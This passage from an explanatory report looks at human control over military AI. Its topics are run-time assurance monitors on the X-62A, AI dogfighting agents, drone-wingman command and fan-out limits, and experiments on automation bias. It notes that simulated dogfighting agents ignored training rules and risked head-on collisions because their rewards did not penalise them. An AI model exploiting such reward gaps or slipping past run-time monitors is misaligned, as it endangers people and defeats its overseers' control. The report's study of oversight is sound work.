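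- if F(x, u) is in S, send the requested command u;
- if F(x, u) is not in S, send the backup's command instead.

An aircraft that starts in S stays in S. If the monitor passes the requested command, the next state is in S because the monitor checked that it would be. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup takes over in a state in S, from which, by definition, it can keep the aircraft safe. The argument holds whatever the complex controller does, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof.

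Here is a simplified dive. A jet is losing w metres of height per second. The backup needs one second to roll the wings level and then accelerates the jet upwards at 40 metres per second squared, roughly a 5g pull minus gravity. The height lost before the jet stops descending is

w + w² / (2 × 40)

With a buffer of 100 metres, the monitor must act at these heights:

| Descent rate (metres per second) | Height lost in recovery (metres) | Lowest safe height with buffer (metres) |
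|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81 | 181 |
| 200 | 700 | 800 |
| 250 | 1,031 | 1,131 |

Suppose the monitor looks 0.1 seconds ahead and the pilot holds a descent of 200 metres per second. At 900 metres, the next state is 880 metres, which is safe, so the pilot keeps control. At 800 metres, the next state would be 780 metres, which is unsafe, so the backup takes over. The jet levels out 100 metres above the ground. The backup could have taken over half a second later (100 / 200) and the jet would still have just missed the ground, which is well within the 1.5-second limit for nuisances.

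The table also shows why a fixed minimum height would not work. A limit of 1,131 metres would constantly interrupt pilots flying low on purpose, while a limit of 181 metres would take effect far too late in a steep dive.

The proof is only as good as its model of the aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother form of run-time assurance on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI can also fly. Instead of switching abruptly, their software blended two commands:

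command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the jet is far from a limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set. In September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights, trying in some of them to break the limits. The software kept the jet inside a virtual fence and between an artificial floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. But the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the jet's response to commands was more complicated than the model assumed. The jet also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as the pilot pushed against the software. A stronger intervention could have reduced this, but would have left the pilot with less control.

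### Why the method does not extend to choosing targets

The rule "do not hit the ground" can be written as an inequality in which height above the terrain is greater than zero. Surveyors can map the terrain in advance, physics predicts the jet's path well, and pulling up is nearly always harmless. Nobody seriously disagrees about what the pilot would want.

For a weapon, the allowed set would have to exclude every attack that breaks the rules of distinction or proportionality, and no sensor directly measures compliance with either rule. Two people can look identical on camera even if only one is taking part in the fighting. To assess compliance, a monitor would need its own classifier, which would be about as hard to verify as the one it was checking.

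The lack of a backup is a smaller problem because a weapon can usually hold its fire. But people can also die when a weapon doesn't fire at an incoming missile, as they did in the barracks at Dhahran. It is harder to know when the weapon should hold its fire.

Run-time assurance can still enforce measurable limits on a weapon, such as the US directive's limits on the time and area of an attack, which are similar to the virtual fence on the X-62A. A verified fence could keep a weapon out of a town, but it could not show whether a truck inside the permitted area was carrying soldiers or refugees.

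### The headset that soldiers did not want

Unlike Auto GCAS, which goes almost unnoticed until the last moment, the US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was supposed to help infantry all the time. The goggles, based on Microsoft's HoloLens, combined night vision and thermal imaging with navigation data and the view through the rifle's sight. Soldiers still decided whether to shoot. In November 2018, the Army signed an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $22 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026).

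The main trial took place at Fort Bragg in May and June 2022. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS and one with its existing equipment. Soldiers also fired on three ranges with each, by day and by night. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reported that the company did better on its missions with the existing equipment. On the range where soldiers manoeuvred in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headaches, eyestrain or neck strain. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that more than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in under three hours.

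Three missions are a small sample, and the soldiers were presumably more used to their old equipment. Practice with the headset might have improved their shooting, but it is less likely to have fixed the headset's poor low-light performance or made it lighter.

Also in 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Army had not defined suitable measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset. By contrast, 19 years before Auto GCAS entered service, its engineers had measured what pilots would tolerate. The Army still bought 5,000 headsets of the first version in 2022 and 5,000 of the second in 2023. Army Times (2026) quoted findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's spending watchdog, that the Army never ran an operational test of the second version and that the third did not adequately fix the problems users had reported.

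In April 2025, the Army approved the transfer of Microsoft's IVAS contract to Anduril and cancelled the planned trial of the headset's third version. DOT&E reported that the Army has no plans to test, produce or field any version of IVAS. The programme cost an estimated $1.8 billion, and nearly 10,000 headsets are going into storage, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026).

The successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, is still at the prototype stage. The Army awarded contracts of $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to the startup Rivet. In June 2026, Task & Purpose reported that Anduril had not yet produced a prototype for the programme, though it was exhibiting its own headset, with the battery moved to the soldier's chest plate. Rivet's chief executive told Terrill (2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, that by October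 the company had delivered its first 70 prototypes, which are glasses instead of a headset. This time, Anduril is to gather feedback from Army brigades through continuous assessments.

Rivet's chief executive wants a soldier to command an AI agent through the glasses, and the agent to command robots and drones, which would go well beyond assisting the wearer. The Congressional Research Service warns that an attacker who gained control of the new system could take command of the drones or make the system misidentify people, which could lead to fratricide or civilian deaths. Soldiers in the 2022 trial complained that they could not tell friend from foe through the goggles even without an attacker interfering.

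## Drone wingmen: the X-62A and Collaborative Combat Aircraft

A drone wingman is an uncrewed jet that flies with a crewed fighter and takes orders from someone in the air, usually the fighter's pilot. This form of manned-unmanned teaming is demanding because the drone must manoeuvre, and perhaps fight, by itself between orders. The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) and wants at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). The Air Force is confident in them partly because of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, taught AI to dogfight.

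### Dogfights in simulation

ACE began with a contest, which *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes from the organisers' side. Eight teams wrote AI agents to fly simulated F-16s in one-on-one gun fights. The best of the organisers' practice opponents learned by trial and error, with a reward for winning (reinforcement learning). It fought stored copies of earlier versions of itself, and fought the better ones more often. Whenever it won often enough, a copy of its current version was added to the stored opponents, and training continued against this slightly harder group.

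In August 2020 the winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, fought an F-16 weapons instructor with the call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, most of them within moments, with very accurate gunfire as the two aircraft first closed on each other. Banger survived those passes for long only in the fifth fight.

The score overstates the agent's ability because the agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor provides, and nobody could be hurt in a collision. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) described the agent's earlier rounds as "playing chicken with enemy fighter jets piloted by computers". According to Defense News (2024), the simulated agents had not yet learned the training rules, or even how to avoid breaking the jet. Since a collision does not harm the program, it has no incentive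 to avoid a head-on gun attack unless its developers write one into its rewards.

### The AI in a real jet

The Air Force Test Pilot School operates the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later flew the virtual-fence tests, and can make it imitate other aircraft. AI agents first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it spent two weeks in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive flying, then attacking, then passing nose to nose. According to the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. From December 2022 to September 2023, the X-62A made 21 flights for the programme, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

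In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), the school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, says the team loaded new software while the jet waited to take off and switched between versions of an agent in the air. The changes often corrected habits the agents had picked up in simulation. Shield AI had bought Heron, and in its *Autonomy for the World*, one of its engineers recalls pilots complaining that the AI closed too aggressively for a gunshot. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. The engineers built it into the training, and the next flights were safer and more precise.

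The agents flew under several safeguards. Each fight had to stop if the jet went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The jet also had a much older system of "safety trips", a form of run-time assurance. It monitors more than 200 limits, and when the jet nears one, it disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot, as The Air Current explains. Two pilots in the cockpit watched the systems, chose which agent would fly and could switch the AI off, though they never had to during the dogfights.

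The safety trips were probably a more important protection than the pilots. If 1,200 miles per hour was the speed at which the two jets closed, which seems likely for a nose-to-nose pass, the gap between them shrank by 1,760 feet every second. On a collision course, they would close 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, and a person can barely notice a mistake in that time, let alone correct it. The school left the trips unchanged when it installed the AI. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, who flew as a safety pilot, called them "hugely important" and said they kept every flight in the low-risk category.

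### How much 21 flights can prove

A speaker in a DARPA video, quoted in TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, said the agents broke no training rules in live flight. That is an improvement on the simulated agents of 2020, and it shows that a team can test machine learning in a fighter without hurting anyone, which was the programme's stated purpose.

It doesn't show that violations are rare. Suppose each flight had a 13% chance of one. The chance of 21 clean flights in a row would then be

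(1 − 0.13)²¹ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. So a clean record of this length cannot confidently rule out a violation on every eighth flight or so. Even this calculation assumes that the same software flew every time, and the team was reprogramming it almost daily.

Officials have also kept the scores of the 2023 dogfights secret. Before judging its agents ready to fly, Shield AI expected them to win more than 90% of the fights they began with an advantage and lose fewer than 10% of those they began on the defensive. Valpiani said at the time that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems.

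According to Aerospace America, students at the school worked with Lockheed Martin throughout 2025 on AI that dodges incoming missiles, and flew it on the X-62A. The Air Force is also converting ordinary F-16s into AI test aircraft, and DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of them in Florida.

### Measuring a pilot's trust

Valpiani defined trust as the aircraft achieving its objective while complying with the norms that human pilots follow. This definition covers the aircraft's behavior but not whether pilots rely on the aircraft to the right degree. ACE funded some of the research on pilots' reliance.

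For *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), Highland, Schnell and colleagues put nine pilots through nine scenarios in real aircraft. An autonomous agent flew each pilot's aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot managed a wider mission on a display. To measure trust without relying on pilots' later accounts, the researchers recorded how often pilots switched the agent off, how much they looked up to check on it and how hard they were working. These measures agreed with conventional questionnaires, but the researchers could not tell from the experiment whether anyone's trust was too high, too low or about right.

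Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, later tested a system that helped pilots divide their attention. Pilots did combat tasks with and without the system during live manoeuvres that an autonomous agent appeared to be flying. With the system, they performed the tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload.

More trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted too little before. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system a great deal. A better test would be to slip in an agent that sometimes misbehaves and count how often pilots catch it. The Air Force has mostly worried that pilots will trust too little. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, warned that fighter pilots would resist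 drone wingmen unless they were completely satisfied that the aircraft were safe to fly with.

### From prototypes to production

General Atomics and Anduril build the first CCAs. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A, and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A, also called Fury. The prototypes first flew in August and October 2025. The Air Force awarded both companies production contracts in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). By the end of July, the first Fury had left Anduril's production line in Ohio and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its FQ-42A (the Y marks a prototype) (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). In October, General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to speed up production. In the most notable weapons test, at the end of the year, a YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120,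 a radar-guided air-to-air missile, from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). The launch tested the engineering of missile release and gave little evidence of how well the drone and its pilot would pick a target.

So the Air Force committed to production before that launch. This isn't necessarily reckless, because it can keep changing the software after buying the aircraft.

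The Air Force buys that software in two parts. Flight software keeps the aircraft stable and on course, while mission software works out how to carry out an order, such as which side to approach a target from. In June the Air Force chose six companies for the mission software, separately from the aircraft contracts, according to Ryan's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (2026). Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* describes a continuing competition with three other firms, so the field may be smaller than six.

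The X-62A has a similar division. Its AI sends commands into what a Lockheed Martin engineer called a "sandbox" within the flight controls. As with run-time assurance, this lets engineers change the AI freely. But the division also splits responsibility. If a drone shoots at the wrong aircraft, the fault may lie in the mission software, in a sensor that another company supplied or in the order itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires someone who understands what the whole system can do, and buying the system in pieces makes that person harder to find.

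### Who gives the orders, and who allows the shot

A 2024 flight test illustrates what commanding such drones could involve. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) and Lockheed Martin put a human "battle manager" with a touchscreen in one jet. The battle manager assigned targets to two AI-controlled jets, which decided how to attack and worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets with simulated weapons.

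Under the US directive, that arrangement would be semi-autonomous. If the battle manager had told the jets to attack any hostile aircraft they found in a block of sky, the same jets would have been autonomous weapons. A pilot under pressure will be tempted to give the broader order because it takes a single tap.

Jamming makes the question more urgent. The original 2012 version of the directive barred an uncrewed aircraft with semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets after losing contact, but let it attack those an operator had already selected. This is reasonable for a fixed target such as a bridge, but a jet flying at 250 metres per second travels 30 km in two minutes. A drone that loses its link must therefore find its assigned target again and recognise it among whatever else is flying, which is the kind of judgment the Patriot software got wrong. Sending the drone home would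 be more cautious, but it would let an enemy with a good jammer disarm the whole fleet, and air forces are unlikely to accept that in a major war.

Australia has tried a different division of labour with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone wingman that Boeing developed there. In December 2025 an MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile. It flew in formation with a crewed F/A-18F, which found and tracked the target. An operator aboard a third aircraft, an E-7A airborne radar plane, gave permission to fire. An E-7A carries a team of operators at consoles and has a much wider view of the sky than a fighter, so its crew has more time and more information to check a target. But the arrangement adds another radio link that can fail, and an enemy would have strong reason to attack a large radar plane.

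### How many drones one person can direct

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for this, called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work usefully without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to give it new instructions. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* treats neglect time as the measure of a robot's autonomy.

Suppose a drone can look after itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's attention. It takes up 15 seconds in every 75, or a fifth of the pilot's time, so the pilot can direct five:

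fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60 / 15 + 1 = 5

The "+ 1" is the drone the pilot is dealing with while the other four look after themselves.

Five is achievable only if the drones need attention at perfectly regular intervals. In practice, two will call at once and one will have to wait. In the table, the averages are the same, but both times vary at random (following exponential distributions) and the pilot answers calls in order.

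| Drones | Share of time the pilot is busy | Average wait for attention (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 3 |
| 3 | 55% | 7 |
| 4 | 69% | 12 |
| 5 | 80% | 19 |

With five drones, about one is waiting at any given moment, even though the pilot is idle a fifth of the time. A 19-second wait wastes a little fuel for a survey drone, but a drone with a missile coming at it may be destroyed in that time.

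Weapons approval makes things worse. If every second call includes a 30-second check of a target, the average interaction doubles to 30 seconds, and fan-out falls to 60 / 30 + 1 = 3. Surprises reduce the other number. If an ambush means that a drone's instructions go stale after 15 seconds instead of 60, fan-out falls to 15 / 15 + 1 = 2. The two tend to arrive together, since an ambush is also when drones ask to shoot, and then

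15 / 30 + 1 = 1.5

which in practice means one drone. All these figures assume that directing drones is the pilot's only job. A pilot who needs half their attention to fly and fight their own jet can manage only half as many.

Fan-out also depends on trust. A pilot who doubts a drone will keep checking on it, which shortens its neglect time however capable it is. If the pilot stops checking, fan-out appears high until something goes wrong.

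Measurements vary widely, from robots that needed two or three operators each to experiments in which one person handled 12 to 16. Much depends on how long it takes to help a machine that needs it. In one study of remote driving, people took an average of 161 seconds to deal with a vehicle that needed them. With a neglect time of 60 seconds, that would give a fan-out of about 1.4. Experiments in which several operators shared a group of robots, backed by simulations, suggest that people do better with some spare capacity than at their limit.

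*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, however, finds that the largest workable team is never smaller than fan-out predicts and is sometimes larger. The two results are compatible because this paper measures the whole team's output. In the example above, a sixth drone would still add about 0.4 of a drone's worth of useful work, but every drone would wait longer. The extra output is worth the longer waits when robots are mapping a field, but not when they need a person's permission to kill someone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a model that predicts team size more accurately than models based on neglect time, and its title suggests that the older models left out the human element.

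This evidence doesn't establish a firm number of CCAs per fighter, but it suggests that two is much more realistic than five, at least if the pilot has to check each target before a shot. A larger number would require either a dedicated controller, as in the Australian test, or drones that request human input less often.

### The case for teaming, and its price

The Air Force wants many cheaper aircraft to fly with its expensive fighters, and it would rather lose a drone than a pilot. It also argues that AI can react faster than a pilot. Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary during the ACE flights, said the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to react, while an AI takes about a microsecond. In remarks quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), he accepted that people could supervise the machine but added, "if you try to intervene,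 you're going to lose".

If intervening means losing, a supervisor who wants to win will not intervene. The "human on the loop" is then present but does not exercise control, which supports the critics' case against autonomous weapons.

Kendall is probably right about dogfights, but most of what a CCA would do is different. Tenths of a second decide a close-range gun fight. An AIM-120 missile can hit aircraft far beyond visual range, and the approach to such a shot usually takes minutes. During that approach, a person can approve the target without much delay and leave the flying to the machine. The difficult cases are close encounters and self-defence, where waiting for approval could lose the aircraft. Since nobody is aboard, the Air Force could accept some of those losses, an option that the crew of a warship under missile attack does not have.

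The same fact makes it easier to take risks. A government may send drones more often, and to places where it would not send a pilot, because it may find their loss easier to accept. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That drone was unarmed, but a wingman with missiles can also start a fight. An opponent also has less reason to hold fire against a jet with no pilot aboard.

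## Experiments on people who take advice from an AI

Soldiers who work with machines have to decide how much to trust the machines' advice. Experimenters can measure how well people judge this by mixing wrong advice with right advice and counting how often people follow each. Following wrong advice is a sign of automation bias. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice that is more reliable than one's own judgment. Armed forces have to guard against both errors, but a warning that makes officers doubt bad advice may make them doubt good advice too.

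### Civilians identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data, and a journal published the results in 2024.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They began with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After each answer, a supposed team member offered an identification, and participants could change their own.

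The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no advice and their first answer was final.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human. Harder rounds raised it more, by 3.5 points for the AI and 4.1 for the human. Participants followed a well-tested human slightly more than a well-tested AI, but followed the AI more when both were still in testing.

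One of the statistical models gives 4.5 points more switching for AI, but this is weak evidence of a general preference for AI. The model includes the rounds without advice, in which nobody could switch, and these lower the average that AI is compared with. That alone would produce a gap of about four points, even if people followed both advisers equally often.

For the best-known result, Horowitz and Kahn combined people's AI knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% further up and fell to 16% at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

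The curve is less certain at the highest level of AI knowledge, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching also isn't always an error, since good advice can correct a wrong answer. Participants who had done badly during practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. In this group, about half of the switches corrected a mistake among those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most.

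Horowitz and Kahn argue that civilians are a reasonable stand-in for soldiers here, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The practice scores cast doubt on this. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who are more or less guessing have little reason to defend their first answer. The experiment is therefore evidence of how people weigh advice on a task they can barely do, but a trained officer should be able to do it.

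### The same test at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and changed their answers in 14% of rounds, compared with 23%.

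The cadets were also better at resisting bad advice. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the predicted chance of adopting the AI's wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and whether the adviser was human or an AI made little difference.

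Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this, because West Point selects its students, the cadets volunteered for the survey, and the civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

Calling the cadets calibrated is also a problem because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets responded sensibly to a false label that they had no way to check. Since both advisers were wrong about half the time, a participant who could see the aircraft clearly did best by ignoring them. That habit would lead to avoidable errors with a real system that is right 95% of the time.

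A highly accurate system might also produce more automation bias than the experiment did. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The study's figure for algorithm aversion is probably too high. It counts cadets as rejecting correct AI advice in 44% of trials, much more often than they accepted wrong advice. But with 236 cadets each playing five easier rounds, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet had no advice to reject because their first answer already matched it.

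### Soldiers deciding whether to strike

The experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, come closer to the decision to approve an attack than identifying an aircraft on a screen does. They built a replica of a decision-support system used for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

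In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias and complains that legal scholars have often assumed it without testing for it.

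The complaint is fair, and this is the largest of these studies to use military personnel. But comparing two advisers cannot show whether people trusted either too much. Someone who approves 90% of the human officers' recommendations and 80% of the software's trusts the software less than the officers, but may still be approving far too many strikes. Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are studying their judgment, while wartime reviewers may have to work through a long list of AI-proposed targets under pressure from commanders. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

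*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled the people and objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference. However, the scenes were simple and participants trusted their own eyes, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 could see their targets only as symbols.

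There is much less evidence on language models. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a test in which four Brazilian Air Force analysts and a language model that could look up documents answered ten questions on doctrine. Three analysts answered every question correctly, while the fourth analyst and the model each got eight right. The model took 7 minutes and the analysts took between 15 and 42. This very small test measured the model's accuracy on doctrine questions, but not how the analysts would have responded to its two wrong answers. No published controlled trial appears to have measured how officers respond to a language model's military advice.

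### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI on a more realistic job, helping battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. In 2025 it held three two-week events in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), where programmers built tools for the battle managers.

| Round | Task | Developer teams | Speed | Output and quality |
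|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out what could and should be done about a target or other object | 5 | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Three times as many valid solutions; software errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon for a target | 7 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | 30 times as many options; errors on a par with people's |
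| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a whole course of action | 7 | Up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% usable, people 48% |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that in the first round, American and Canadian battle managers fought a simulated battle without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the same order. The crews had therefore already had some practice when they used the tools, which may explain part of the improvement. A group that fought both battles without AI would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

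In the second round, the tools ranked the available weapons and often gave reasons. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, a battle manager said the job took about ten minutes without them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. That is about 300 per problem, too many for anyone to check in the time. A battle manager would look at the top few, so the ranking matters at least as much as the number of options.

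Early remarks about this round were less favorable. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude said that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI had produced ten in eight seconds, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather.

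Four months later, the Air Force announced that the best tool in the third round had produced usable plans 97% of the time. This is compatible with Claude's statement, which was about the second round. In that round, only about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, though a single correction would have raised that above 90%. The claim that software errors were "on par" with people's is also consistent with these results, because people make many errors at this kind of work, and more than half of their plans in the third round were unusable.

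Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave several caveats about the 97% figure in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The figure is for the best of several tools, and the Air Force has not published the others' scores. The company behind that tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read them. The human planners had about 20 pages to absorb and an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, and one of them was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund also said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

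The simulation also left out most weather. Staff added events such as airfield closures by hand, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Claude's example of a subtle mistake in the second round was about weather, so the third round was a weak test of whether programmers had fixed that kind of mistake.

The Air Force's accounts do not give the size of the crews or identify who judged whether a plan was usable. The Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance wing collected data on the crews' performance and workload in the second round, but that does not establish who scored the plans or whether the scorers knew which ones came from a machine. Without those details, it is hard to know how far to trust the percentages. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later round with a mixed Space Force and Air Force crew but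 gives no performance figures.

The most serious gap for the question of human control is that the third round's figures compare a machine with people working without it. The Air Force has not published the share of usable plans when people worked with the tools. One participant called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions", so someone had to find and repair the rest.

### When a team does better than its members

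Adding a person to a good machine can improve or worsen the result. Suppose a machine correctly identifies 90 of 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile, and a person working alone gets 80 right. Both are right on 74 aircraft and both are wrong on 4. Only the machine is right on 16, and only the person is right on 6.

The person and the AI disagree on 22 aircraft (16 + 6). Where they agree, the person has no reason to change the answer. The team's score therefore depends on how the person settles the disagreements.

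| What the person does when they disagree | Right answers accepted from the machine (of 16) | Own right answers kept (of 6) | Team's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0 | 6 | 80 |
| Always accepts the machine's answer | 16 | 0 | 90 |
| Tosses a coin | 8 | 3 | 85 |
| Misjudges most disagreements | 4 | 1 | 79 |
| Judges most disagreements well | 14 | 5 | 93 |

A person who settles disagreements with the machine by tossing a coin makes the team worse than the machine alone, and a person who misjudges most disagreements makes it worse than either of them alone. An operator could misjudge most disagreements if stress leads them to overrule the machine when it is right and a convincing display leads them to accept its mistakes.

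To beat the machine, the person must correct more of its mistakes than they introduce. In the last row, the person corrects five mistakes and introduces two, for a net gain of three. This requires the person to know something that the machine doesn't, and to recognise when that knowledge applies. Even if the person always knew when to overrule the machine, this team would reach only 96, because both members are wrong about the other four.

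The task gets harder as machines improve. If the operator could correct only one mistake per hundred aircraft, a single unjustified override would cancel the benefit. The operator must also keep making independent judgments, because an operator who starts to rely on the machine may stop noticing the six aircraft that only they would have identified.

In DASH 3, people produced usable plans only half as often as the best tool. The published figures do not measure how well people spot flaws in a finished plan, which is the skill oversight depends on. People may be much better at that than at writing a plan in a hurry, so the result does not show that they should simply accept the tool's plans.

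### Which remedies work

Explanations are the most popular remedy. *Black Box Warfare* found that they reduced aversion to AI, and its abstract also reports more thoughtful evaluations. But greater acceptance is an improvement only when the recommendation is good. A convincing test would include bad recommendations and check whether explanations help people reject them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, who found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The review favours designs that make people check the output for themselves.

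Confidence scores could help people choose which recommendations to check. The aircraft experiments tested a cruder aid, a description of how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. This description hardly affected civilians but had a larger effect on cadets, who believed it although it was uninformative. A score for each recommendation would be more useful if it were accurate, meaning that the machine is right nine times out of ten when it reports 90% confidence. This accuracy is difficult to maintain in war because an enemy will try to create situations that the designers did not test.

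The cadets' results suggest that training may help, but the two groups compared differed in many ways. Researchers could get stronger evidence by training a random half of a group of officers and then giving all of them the same mixture of good and bad advice. The content of the training also matters, since the Army trained Patriot crews to trust a system that tests had shown to be unreliable.

A forced delay gives people time to think, but the aircraft experiments did not compare decisions with and without one. Whether there is time for a delay depends on the task. If a tool produces a plan in one minute instead of 19, a crew could spend ten minutes checking it and still finish eight minutes sooner. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide could not spend that long checking. Even when a delay is feasible, a commander who bought the tool for its speed may be reluctant to spend most of the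 time saved on checking.

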